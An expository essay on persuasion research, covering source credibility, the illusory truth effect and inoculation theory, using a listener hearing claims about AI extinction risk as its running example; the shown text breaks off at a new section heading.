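# How prior exposure and the messenger affect acceptance of unfamiliar claims

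## Accepting a claim one has never met before

An unfamiliar claim is one that the hearer has no settled opinion on and knows little about. Persuasion research, a branch of social psychology, studies how people respond to such claims when they can't easily check them. For example, someone who has used a chatbot a few times and has no view on where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading might hear a podcast guest say that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The claim is large and partly technical, and the listener is probably hearing it while driving or washing up.

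A listener deciding whether to believe a guest's claim can rely on the argument, if the guest gives one. She can also rely on familiarity. She may half remember a headline or film with a similar message, and people tend to judge a statement truer when they have met it before (the illusory truth effect). Or she can rely on what she knows of the guest, such as a job title, a manner of speaking and a possible interest in selling a book. These influences are mixed together in ordinary listening, so experimenters vary one and hold the others constant. For example, they may play the same recording to two groups and tell only one of them that it comes from a professor's report.

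Here, acceptance means judging a claim true or likely. A prior attitude is an opinion on the matter that the hearer holds before hearing the message. The podcast listener has none, so hers is a case of attitude formation, which means forming a first opinion rather than changing an existing one. A messenger cue is anything about the speaker, apart from the argument, that a hearer uses to judge the claim. One such cue is source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the hearer takes the speaker to be.

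Having no attitude toward something is different from knowing nothing about it. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, point out that a person can know a good deal about mobile phones and have no opinion of a new brand, while many voters prefer a candidate whose background they do not know. The podcast listener may know well what a chatbot does and still have no opinion about extinction.

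### Two accounts of persuasion

By the 1970s psychologists had run many persuasion experiments but agreed on few conclusions. An expert speaker increased agreement in some studies, made no difference in others and reduced agreement in a few. Two models, developed independently around 1980, explained some of this inconsistency by how hard the hearer was thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue instead for a single route to persuasion, credit these two models with inspiring most later research.

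In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine everything they hear. Elaboration is their word for careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. It ranges from none to scrutiny of every argument, depending on a person's motivation and ability. Personal relevance and enjoyment of thinking raise motivation. Knowledge of the topic raises ability, while distraction or an obscure message lowers it. When motivation and ability are both high, people take the central route, in which they weigh the arguments, relate them to what they know and form a view from the result. When either is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's credentials.

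The most important case for unfamiliar claims is a hearer who wants to think the claim through but cannot. Petty and Cacioppo expect her to process what she can and then rely on cues. Even if the podcast listener cared about AI, she would therefore also need time and some background knowledge to judge the argument on its merits.

In this model, whether information counts as an argument or a cue depends on the hearer. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains and lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may find real arguments in the list, while a teenage non-smoker may notice only that there are a lot of reasons. The picture bears on the brand's merits for a teenage smoker who cares about image, but is just pleasant scenery to an older person who does not smoke.

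Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model covers much of the same ground but explains more explicitly when people stop thinking. Systematic processing is effortful, while heuristic processing applies a learned rule of thumb, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness", to an easily noticed cue. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes two principles that govern which mode people use. Under the least effort principle, people prefer the less effortful mode, other things equal. Under the sufficiency principle, they keep working until they are as confident in their judgment as they want to be. A person who reaches that confidence with a rule of thumb stops there; otherwise, she goes on to consider the arguments if she is able to.

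The gap between the confidence a hearer wants and the confidence she has can widen because she wants more, as when she thinks the question may affect her children, or because a cue she relied on turns out to be unreliable. Maheswaran and Chaiken observed the second case in an experiment. Participants who believed their task was unimportant processed the message systematically only when its content clashed with the cue they had been given beforehand. Those who thought the task was important processed it systematically whether or not there was a clash.

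Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that Petty and Cacioppo treat their two routes as mutually exclusive, whereas the heuristic-systematic model allows both kinds of processing to affect the same judgment at once. That reading is hard to reconcile with Petty and Cacioppo's description of a trade-off in which cues become relatively less important as scrutiny increases. The two models make similar predictions about the podcast listener. She will rely on the guest because she knows little about the subject and is only half paying attention.

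### The evidence for a shift from speaker to argument

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave undergraduates the transcript of an interview in which a university administrator either praised students or called them irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six reasons why people should sleep much less than eight hours or why the university should move to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, while the rest expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected the same topic changed their opinions more when they read six reasons, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. The others changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, regardless of the number of reasons. About ten days later, an experimenter telephoned the students, claiming to be conducting a campus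 survey, and found that opinion changes based on the arguments had lasted better than those based on the administrator's likability.

Readers can count arguments without thinking about them, so the number of arguments in this design may itself have worked as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman noticed this weakness, so in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981) they kept the number at eight and varied the quality. They played 145 students a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. Each student heard that the university might introduce it either the next year or in ten years, and that the recording was based on a report by either a high-school class or a national commission led by a Princeton professor. When the examination was ten years off, students agreed significantly more with the commission than with the high-school class. When it might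 affect them personally, the source made no significant difference, and the quality of the arguments made more difference than it had for the distant examination.

The result is often cited as evidence that people shift from relying on the speaker to judging the argument, but the statistical evidence is weaker for the speaker's role than for the argument's. The interaction between relevance and expertise was only just significant (F = 3.92, p < .05), while the interaction between relevance and argument quality was more clearly so (F = 6.05, p < .02). Petty and colleagues classed arguments as "strong" if they had drawn mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest. The experiment therefore shows that attentive listeners respond to arguments that people like them find convincing, which may not be the sound ones.

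As a check in the same experiment, students rated how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. They rated the commission 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the author 7.6, while those who heard the weak ones gave a rating of 4.9. The strength of the arguments therefore affected the author's perceived qualifications more than his credentials did. A podcast guest with no title might also become credible by making strong arguments, if the listener can follow them.

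### What a speaker's standing can do

Hearers can use a speaker's standing as a shortcut in place of the argument, but when they think harder, it can also serve as an argument itself. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) gives the example of an attractive person endorsing a beauty product, whose appearance is some visible evidence that the product works. Similarly, if a guest who builds AI systems says that engineers do not understand the systems they build, the guest's being one of those engineers is part of the evidence for the claim.

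A messenger's standing can also bias how people interpret the arguments. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran showed this in 1994 with a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100, about which nobody could have had a prior attitude. Participants read a favourable description attributed either to the magazine *Consumer Reports* or to a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak ones or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed that their opinion would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area, while the rest believed neither.

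According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, readers with little at stake followed the source and ignored the quality of the description. Readers with more at stake followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak, even when the source pointed the other way. But when the description was ambiguous, the source influenced even these readers' careful thinking. They had more favourable thoughts about the machine when they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports* than when they believed it came from Kmart.

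This pattern seems the most likely one for an attentive lay listener who hears an argument about extinction from AI. She lacks the knowledge to judge the argument, so it is neither obviously good nor obviously bad to her. The experiment concerned a consumer product, so applying its result to AI is an inference. But the bias arose when readers put real effort into a case they could not settle, which fits her situation well.

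Petty and Briñol add two further effects. Doubt about a speaker can make people think more. In one experiment they describe, participants scrutinised a message more closely when its source seemed doubtful than when it seemed clearly trustworthy. A speaker's standing can also change how confident people are in thoughts they have already had. Tormala, Briñol and Petty had participants read a case for a new painkiller, and only afterwards told them that it came from a federal agency or from a 14-year-old's class report. The agency persuaded more than the schoolchild when the case was strong but less when it was weak, because learning that the source was credible made readers trust their own objections.

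Credentials changed people's confidence in their thoughts only when people learned of the credentials after the message. When people learned of them first, the credentials influenced the thoughts themselves, as with the XT-100. Podcast hosts usually introduce guests at the start, so a guest's credentials probably influence listeners' thoughts in this second way.

### Belief, concern and action

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues. In the examination study, students rated a proposal as good or bad and wise or foolish, and said how much they agreed with it. This is not quite the same as judging a factual claim true, since someone can conclude that AI could cause extinction without wanting that to be true.

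Accepting a claim also doesn't determine how much she cares about it. She may put the chance at five per cent and hardly think of it again, or put it at one per cent and lie awake worrying. Even if she is worried, she may not act, because she sees nothing useful to do or has more pressing troubles. Petty and Briñol list beliefs, emotions, attitudes and behaviour as separate things that a persuader may try to change. They expect each to influence the others, though in the early 1970s some psychologists doubted whether attitudes predicted behaviour at all.

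An experimenter who wants to study belief, concern and action has to measure each separately. A survey can measure belief by asking people how likely extinction is, and concern by asking how worried they are or where they rank AI among other problems. Measuring action requires a record of something they did, such as donating or writing to a representative. How people form an opinion may affect how closely the three are linked. Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer and predict behaviour better than attitudes that rest on a cue. A listener who believes the guest only because he is a professor might therefore report the belief straight after the programme but rarely act on it.

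### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments use different scales, so researchers who want to compare them convert the results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference. It is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two group averages and s is the pooled standard deviation of the groups. Suppose people rate a claim from 0 to 10, and the pooled standard deviation of their ratings is 2. If those who heard the claim from an expert rate it 1.5 points higher on average than those who heard it from a layman, d is 0.75.

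The letters d and g both stand for this quantity. The simple formula slightly overstates the true difference in small samples, and many authors today write g for the corrected figure and d for the uncorrected one. Kumkale and colleagues do the reverse. The correction is small, about two per cent for two groups of twenty, so for most purposes the two are interchangeable.

A more intuitive reading is the chance of superiority: the probability that a person drawn at random from one group scores higher than a person drawn at random from the other. Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation s. The difference between two randomly drawn people then has an average of d × s and a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances of the two scores add. The chance that this difference is above zero is

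Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When d is zero the chance is 50%, a coin toss. A d of 0.37 gives about 60%. A d of 0.75, which is what Kumkale and colleagues report for credibility among hearers with neither a prior attitude nor much knowledge, gives about 70%. That figure does not mean that the credible speaker persuaded 70% of the audience. If one picks a listener from each group, the one who heard the credible speaker will be the more favourable of the two about seven times in ten.

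## How repetition makes a claim seem truer

The podcast listener who half remembers a headline about AI and extinction may find the guest's claim more believable for that reason alone. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported an effect of this kind in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes how participants judged the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In two later sessions, they judged a mixture of new and repeated statements. They rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and the false ones gained as much as the true ones, although participants had been given no further reason to believe either.

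### A standard experiment, step by step

Hasher and colleagues compared each rating of a statement with the previous rating of that statement. Most researchers now compare repeated statements with new ones in a single session. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) used this design with 567 people in Britain. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had any data, so the result could not affect whether the study was published.

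The researchers first needed statements that hardly anyone could check from memory. Small groups of people rated 240 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and the researchers kept the 64 true and 64 false statements whose average ratings were closest to the middle of the scale. These included the true statement that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella and the false statement that a galactic year takes 2,500 Earth years.

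In the exposure phase, participants read 64 of these statements and sorted each under a topic, such as geography or sport. The sorting made them read the statements without thinking about whether they were true. In the test phase, immediately afterward, they rated 32 statements on the seven-point scale, 16 that they had just read and 16 that were new. The researchers rotated the statements so that each was new to some participants and repeated for others. Any difference between the average ratings of new and repeated statements therefore had to come from the repetition, not the statements themselves.

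Repeated statements averaged 4.80 and new ones 4.12, a difference of 0.68 points. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so one earlier reading moved the average rating from about "could be either" to about "slightly more likely true than false", well short of conviction. But the effect was common. Across this session and three later ones, 85% of participants gave the repeated statements a higher average rating than the new ones.

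### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. The average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which corresponds to a chance of superiority of about 60%.

That average already includes a correction for small-study effects. In this literature the less precise studies reported larger effects than the more precise ones, which is what one would see if small studies with disappointing results had stayed in the drawer. Ye and colleagues also cite a review in which 96% of studies reported a significant effect, a suspiciously high share. Their correction fits a line through the results:

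gᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × SEᵢ²

Here gᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error, which is usually larger in smaller studies. The corrected estimate is the intercept b₀, the effect that the line gives for a study with no sampling error.

Missing data are a further difficulty. The original papers left out the standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects and, for 282, the correlation between a person's ratings of repeated and new statements. A precise calculation needs that correlation because the same person rates both. Ye and colleagues filled these gaps with estimates, and the average effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they chose. In the *Peer Review File* for their paper, a statistical reviewer warned that filling in the correlations might make the confidence interval too narrow. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research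 on the illusory truth effect*, had earlier met the same problem of missing data. They concluded that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was impossible and catalogued 93 articles instead.

So the average is less certain than its interval suggests. It is much more certain that the effect exists, because the registered report found it in a large sample with a plan fixed in advance.

The size of the effect also varies widely. Adding the variances that Ye and colleagues estimate within and between studies gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the true effects, which is larger than the average effect. They suspect that converting all the results to standardised differences exaggerates this spread. Even so, some experimental set-ups must produce large effects and others none, and much of the difference seems to depend on what happens when people first encounter a statement.

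### What people do at the first encounter

Ye and colleagues sorted the effects by features of the experiments. These are their averages for each group:

| Feature of the experiment | g | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Participants did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Participants only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
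| A cue marked the statement as false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A cue marked the statement as true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |

When participants had to judge at the outset whether a statement was true, repetition made little difference later. Perhaps the question led them to draw on what they knew. They may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it to be consistent. This protection against repetition seems short-lived. According to Ye and colleagues, it appears mainly when the test follows soon after and is gone after about two days. This may be why Hasher and colleagues found an effect of repetition even though their participants judged truth from the first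 session, since the sessions were weeks apart.

The negative figure for cues of falsity means that participants judged repeated statements *less* true than new ones, apparently because they remembered the cues that had accompanied them. These group averages do not adjust for other differences between the experiments, so the reversal may not hold beyond the existing studies. Unlike cues attached to particular statements, general warnings that some statements would be false had no reliable effect.

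Ye and colleagues made an exploratory comparison of several kinds of falsity cue. The estimate was −0.73 (16 effects) for cues about the source, such as an experimenter saying that every statement in a female voice was false. It was −0.57 (seven effects) for hedging phrases such as "it is unlikely that", and −1.12 (seven effects) for telling participants only later which statements were false. For labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute a claim, it was 0.04 (five effects), which is no reliable change.

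These figures are hard to interpret. If they were all group averages, their weighted mean would be near −0.7, not −0.18. They make more sense as differences from statements without a cue, because the overall regression gives a similar difference of −0.66. A reviewer also noticed that the counts for the cue types did not add up to the total. The safest conclusion is that a clear sign of an unreliable source can cancel the effect of repetition, and perhaps reverse it.

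The doubts a podcast listener might have about a guest are also much vaguer than a rule that everything one voice says is false. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Henkel and Mattson in which repetition made statements seem truer even though participants knew the source was unreliable. Ye and colleagues suggest that source cues help only if people still remember them when they judge the statement, and memory of a source tends to fade.

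The smaller effect for headlines matters because headlines are closer than trivia to the claims people encounter outside a laboratory. One possible reason for the difference is that misinformation researchers often use real headlines without checking that they are ambiguous, so participants may find them easier to judge than trivia. A social media format may also make readers more skeptical.

### Why repetition has this effect

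The most common explanation relies on processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to read or understand. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable because, as reviewers in the *Peer Review File* note, a claim also feels easy when it is coherent, when it fits what one knows or when many people share it. People make a mistake when they treat ease from other sources as a sign of truth too.

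If repetition makes claims seem truer by making them easier to process, then claims that are easier to process should seem truer even without repetition. Some experiments support this explanation. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as truer when the print was easier to read or the speech was easier to understand. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which experimenters taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect of repetition reversed.

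Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory instead attributes the effect of repetition to links between ideas in memory. Suppose someone reads that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days, one of Hassan and Barber's trivia statements. She knows what giraffes and pregnancies are but has never connected them with that number. Reading the sentence creates a connection. When she sees it again, its parts are already linked in her memory, and this coherence makes the statement seem true. On this theory, the coherence is also part of the reason the statement is easier to read the second time.

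The two explanations therefore overlap, and many findings fit both. Repeating a statement in different words should make it seem truer under either explanation, since a paraphrase makes the idea easier to grasp and strengthens the same connections. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetition (g = 0.36) and paraphrase (g = 0.63, from only 16 effects).

One way to separate the two explanations is to make a new statement easier to see, for example by printing it in stronger contrast. This adds ease but no connections in memory, so it should make the statement seem truer only if ease itself has that effect. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) reports that such manipulations have given mixed results, while repetition works reliably. That seems to favour referential theory. But changing the contrast may add less ease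 than a second reading does, and the reviewers point out that a fair test would need the two to feel equally easy.

Researchers can also repeat a statement's words while changing how they relate to one another. Each word should then be easier to read, but the statement's meaning would conflict with what participants saw before. Udry and Barber argue that this kind of repetition does not make a statement seem truer. This counts against the idea that familiar words are enough to produce the effect, though a defender of fluency could reply that the effect depends on how easily people grasp the meaning.

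Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed response times with a diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to answer "true" or "false". The model separates how fast evidence builds up, any initial leaning towards one answer, and the time spent on everything else, such as reading. In their first experiment, with 75 participants, repetition made people read faster, lean towards "true" from the start and gather evidence for "true" more quickly. In a second experiment, participants read a question and then judged a one-word answer. When the researchers analysed only the time spent on the answer, repetition still produced the initial leaning but no longer made evidence build up faster. More than one process therefore seems to be involved, and explaining the effect by fluency or coherence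 alone may be too simple.

Gilbert proposed a more pessimistic view, that people at first believe any idea they entertain and have to make an effort to reject it afterwards. *Illusory implications* contrasts this with the fluency account, in which earlier exposure changes how a statement feels but may not have changed anyone's beliefs at the time.

### More repetitions and longer gaps

Hassan and Barber tested how the effect grows with repetition. In their second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated how true these and some new statements seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, compared with 4.26 for those seen once, 4.78 for those seen nine times and 4.87 for those seen 27 times. The first showing added 0.62 points, about as much as the next 26 combined (0.61).

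Their other experiment, with up to nine showings, had a similar pattern. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic because ratings followed the logarithm of the number of showings more closely than the number itself. That comparison rules out a straight line but does not establish the exact curve, and the averages hardly rose after nine showings. Many people also dropped out of the second experiment. Of the 151 who agreed to take part, little more than a third are in the final analysis.

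Readers have no reason to suspect a motive behind trivia statements on a plain screen. Koch and Zerback put the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty into a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, and repeated it up to seven times. According to Hassan and Barber, repetition made the claim more believable, but readers also noticed that the speaker was trying to persuade them and trusted him less, which worked against the gain in belief. A podcast guest who keeps bringing up extinction could provoke the same resistance. When several people make the claim, the question is instead how independent they are.

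The registered report by Henderson, Simons and Barr tested how the effect of repetition changes over time. Participants came back a day, a week and a month after the first session, and each time rated 16 of the original statements that they had not yet rated, along with 16 new ones. The advantage of repeated statements fell from 0.68 points to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month, when it was still statistically significant.

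This finding contradicts an earlier theory that the effect should grow as people forget where they read something and begin to credit it to a better source. It also differs from the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, where delay made no consistent difference. The average effect there was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer gaps. Henderson and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point because they followed the same people on the same set of statements, whereas Ye and colleagues had to compare studies that also differed in other ways.

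A single headline therefore probably has little influence on the listener a month later, but regular reminders may have more. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results suggesting that repetitions work better spread out than close together, though they did not test this in their two experiments.

### Implausible claims and the role of knowledge

Extinction from AI sounds absurd to some listeners, unlike a piece of obscure trivia, and researchers disagree about whether repetition makes absurd claims seem truer. The meta-analysis cites Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) for an exception with highly implausible claims. But Hassan and Barber report that the same researchers found an effect for fake news headlines, even ones tagged as false or contrary to participants' politics. They also credit Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) with finding an effect for statements as implausible as "The earth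 is a perfect square", though the meta-analysis lists that paper among those that found exceptions. Schmidt and Heck cite Lacassagne and colleagues (2022) as further evidence that the effect occurs even when people have substantial or certain knowledge.

Part of the conflict may come from how acceptance is measured. Suppose people answer "true" when a statement seems plausible enough, its plausibility is normally distributed across people, and repetition raises it by 0.37 standard deviations for everyone. A statement that 50% of people initially accept would then rise to 64%, while one that only 2% accept would rise to about 5%. A small experiment could easily miss that rise of three percentage points, even though repetition increased plausibility by the same amount in both cases.

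A deeper disagreement is about whether people use knowledge or fluency first. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who demonstrably knew better. They compared two models of how a person answers. In both, K is the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, F that she relies on fluency and answers "true", and G that she guesses "true" if she uses neither.

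If knowledge comes first, she uses fluency only when she can't retrieve the answer. The probability that she calls a false statement true is then

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first, she consults her knowledge only when the statement does not feel easy, and the probability becomes

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The order can make a large difference. Suppose she would recognise a certain falsehood nine times out of ten (K = 0.9), she guesses evenly (G = 0.5), and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. The chance that she calls the falsehood true rises from 5% to 6% if knowledge comes first, but from 5% to 24% if fluency comes first. For a statement she knows nothing about (K = 0), the chance rises from 50% to 60% in both models.

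Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, but the data were fairly limited. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses their second experiment, describes judgments by 39 participants on 176 statements.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, published online in December 2025, challenges the comparison. In the original knowledge-first model, different combinations of F and G gave identical predictions, so the data could not determine either. The model also assumed that people recognise falsehoods as easily as truths. But the true sentence "desert animals often sleep by day" matches what a person has stored in memory, while to recognise its false counterpart, the person has to recall the right answer and compare the two. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, the two models did about equally well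 on existing data. They then ran two experiments with 324 participants in all, and included falsehoods that almost anyone would recognise because the models differ most on these. The results favoured the knowledge-first model.

Schmidt and Heck reached a less definite conclusion a month later. In three experiments they varied the proportion of true statements, which should change how people guess without changing what they know. Repetition made participants worse at telling true statements from false ones, as expected if fluency comes first. But a knowledge-first model could still fit the data if it allowed knowledge to differ between true and false statements. They also cautioned that F may include familiarity or recognition as well as fluency.

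Neither model includes the gradual shift in plausibility illustrated by the 2% statement, and that shift would also produce small effects for absurd claims. It therefore remains unclear whether people use knowledge or fluency first. The order matters most for people who know the subject. It could determine whether an AI researcher resists a familiar but mistaken claim about how models work, but a listener without relevant knowledge has nothing to retrieve in either case.

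### Believing and liking

Repeated exposure to a neutral, unfamiliar thing, such as an unknown shape or word, can also make people like it more, which Zajonc called the mere-exposure effect. Many psychologists explain this by processing fluency, as they do the effect on perceived truth. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking increased up to about 62 exposures and then declined, whereas they saw no decline in perceived truth up to 27 exposures.

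Participants in mere-exposure experiments rate how much they like something, while those in illusory-truth experiments rate how true it is. Ye and colleagues included only studies that asked about truth, leaving out those that asked only about agreement or belief. The difference between liking a claim and judging it true is important when the claim is unwelcome. After hearing about extinction from AI many times, a listener may think it more likely and still dislike the idea as much as before. She might also grow fond of a guest she hears every week without finding his claims any more convincing.

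### From trivia to a forecast about AI

A claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction resembles the statements in these experiments in some ways. The listener can't check it, hears it while doing something else, and will probably encounter it in different wordings. Hearing a claim rather than reading it does not seem to weaken the effect much. In the meta-analysis, the effect was g = 0.30 for spoken statements and 0.38 for written ones, and the difference was not significant.

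Nobody can yet know whether a forecast is true. Ye and colleagues list materials ranging from trivia and advertising to conspiracy theories, but they do not mention forecasts. In the closest categories, the effect size was 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims and 0.31 for statements that nobody could verify, each based on only 12 effects. Repetition thus appears to make claims seem truer even when there is no fact to be right or wrong about, but there is much less evidence for this than for trivia.

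Another difference is whether people already hold an opinion. Henderson, Simons and Barr warn that their findings may not extend to topics on which people hold strong beliefs. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* suggests that such beliefs do not always protect people, since repetition made the claims seem truer even to those who accepted the science. The podcast listener has no such opinion to protect her.

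Her first reaction to the claim may matter more. People rarely wonder for long whether a giraffe is pregnant for 425 days, but "AI could kill everyone" may make her ask at once whether it is true. In the laboratory, asking that question greatly reduced the effect of repetition, at least for a day or two. If she instead dismisses the claim as science fiction, she may remember that judgment along with the claim, and hearing it again might then make it little more believable, or even less so. If she hears it while washing up and doesn't consider whether it is true, she is more like the participants who only read or listened. These are extrapolations, because no experiment described here tested such reactions to a forecast.

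People may hear that AI threatens humanity and, just as often, that such warnings are hype. Experiments on the illusory truth effect usually repeat a statement without also repeating its denial. If both claims become more familiar, repetition might not move people toward either one, and which one they heard first or who they heard it from could matter more.

Even without a rival message, the expected change is modest. In the registered report, reading a claim once beforehand raised its average rating by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale when the test came immediately, and by 0.14 points when it came a month later. A shift of that size might make a listener slightly more willing to take the claim seriously, but it would rarely convince her.

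## What a weak first version does to a stronger later one

In the experiments on repetition, people saw the same statement twice, or a statement and a close paraphrase of it. Outside the laboratory, a claim often comes back in a different version, and the first version may have been a poor one. Suppose a colleague tells the podcast listener over lunch that AI will kill everyone because computers will learn to hate their makers, and she laughs. A year later she hears a guest argue carefully for the same conclusion without relying on hatred. Some members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, think people who have heard a garbled version of an idea tend to dismiss a good version later, which they call inoculation. They would expect the lunch conversation to make her more likely to dismiss the guest's argument.

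On LessWrong, the idea goes back to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014). The title refers to the old practice of giving people cowpox, a mild disease, to protect them from smallpox. Alexander imagines telling a religious person that Christianity is false because Jesus is a copy of the warrior-god Mithras. The believer finds in a history book that this is wrong, and is then more skeptical of the next argument against Christianity, even before hearing it.

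Alexander's main concern, however, was that people who spend their time debunking homeopathy and moon-landing hoaxes come to think that all false beliefs are obvious, and so stop doubting their own. He offered the Mithras story as an illustration and ran no experiment. The believer in the story also has a faith to protect and checks the bad argument, unlike the listener at lunch, who has no opinion to protect.

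A later LessWrong post, no longer online, connected the idea to inferential distance, the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to tell her. The term comes from the essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, which gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a powerful reason because he knows how often simple theories have won in the history of science. Someone without that background hears a mildly interesting remark and wonders why the biologist is so sure. According to the essay, humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who shared all their background knowledge, so anyone who said something without obvious support was a liar or an idiot. Listeners still react that way, so a speaker who skips a step seems crazy to them.

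The evolutionary story is conjecture, but the remark about skipped steps is plausible. An argument that AI could cause human extinction has several steps, and a colleague with five minutes to explain it will leave some out.

Inferential distance explains why the conversation at lunch fails, but not why that failure should make the podcast less convincing a year later. The lunch could even help, since the guest has less to explain if the colleague got one new concept across. For the harm to last, the listener has to carry something over from the first hearing, such as a ready objection or the feeling that she already knows the argument.

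If idea inoculation is real and strong, less convincing advocates should keep quiet, and more convincing ones should prefer long conversations with a few people to brief mentions to many. If the effect is small or absent, following this advice would mean fewer people hear the idea, with little or no benefit in return.

### What McGuire's experiments protected

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He studied beliefs that nobody disputes, for example that people should brush their teeth after every meal if they can, or that mental illness is not contagious. He compared these beliefs to a body raised without germs. People who have never heard such a belief challenged have had no practice in defending it and no reason to practise, so he expected the first serious attack to weaken it a lot.

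In a typical experiment, participants first discovered that the belief was open to challenge. McGuire called this "threat" and thought it gave people a motive to prepare a defence. The participants then read a few weakened arguments against the belief, each with a refutation. In a later session they read a full-strength attack and rated how far they still agreed with the belief. Other participants read only arguments in favour of the belief before the attack, or had no preparation.

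McGuire and his collaborator Demetrios Papageorgis found that an attack badly weakened the beliefs of people who had no preparation. Reading supportive arguments beforehand helped only a little. Reading objections along with their refutations preserved much more of the belief, and gave some protection against objections that the refutations had not mentioned. This last result matters for idea inoculation because the guest's argument differs from the colleague's.

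In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation. Compared with no preparation, inoculation increased resistance by about d = 0.43, so a randomly chosen inoculated person would hold on to their original position better than a randomly chosen uninoculated person about 62% of the time. Banas and Rains found no reliable difference in resistance between attacks that used the refuted arguments and attacks that used new ones.

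But his procedure differs from the lunch in two ways. His participants already held the belief under attack, as did almost everyone around them, and the experimenters supplied the refutation. If the listener has no opinion about extinction and nobody answers the colleague, both main parts of the treatment are missing. Later researchers have tried inoculation on people whose attitudes were neutral or opposed, but they too supplied refutations rather than just letting a weak argument fail.

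One could object that the colleague does threaten beliefs the listener holds. Even if she has never thought about extinction from AI, she may take it for granted that machines do what people build them to do, or that predictions of the end of the world are always wrong. These beliefs resemble McGuire's truisms, since she has probably never had to defend them. She can also come up with her own refutation, such as that computers have no feelings and so cannot hate anyone. But this probably would not protect her as well as a prepared refutation, since McGuire and Papageorgis found that people who read a refutation resisted the later attack better than people who had to write their own.

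McGuire's procedure much more closely resembles a newspaper column which reports that some people expect a robot uprising, then explains that computers have no desires and that somebody can always pull the plug. Readers learn that their ordinary view of machines is under challenge, and they get a weak version of that challenge along with a rebuttal. On McGuire's evidence, such a column could well make them harder to persuade later. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about critics who describe the argument badly and then rebut it than about supporters who explain it badly.

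### Knowing what is coming

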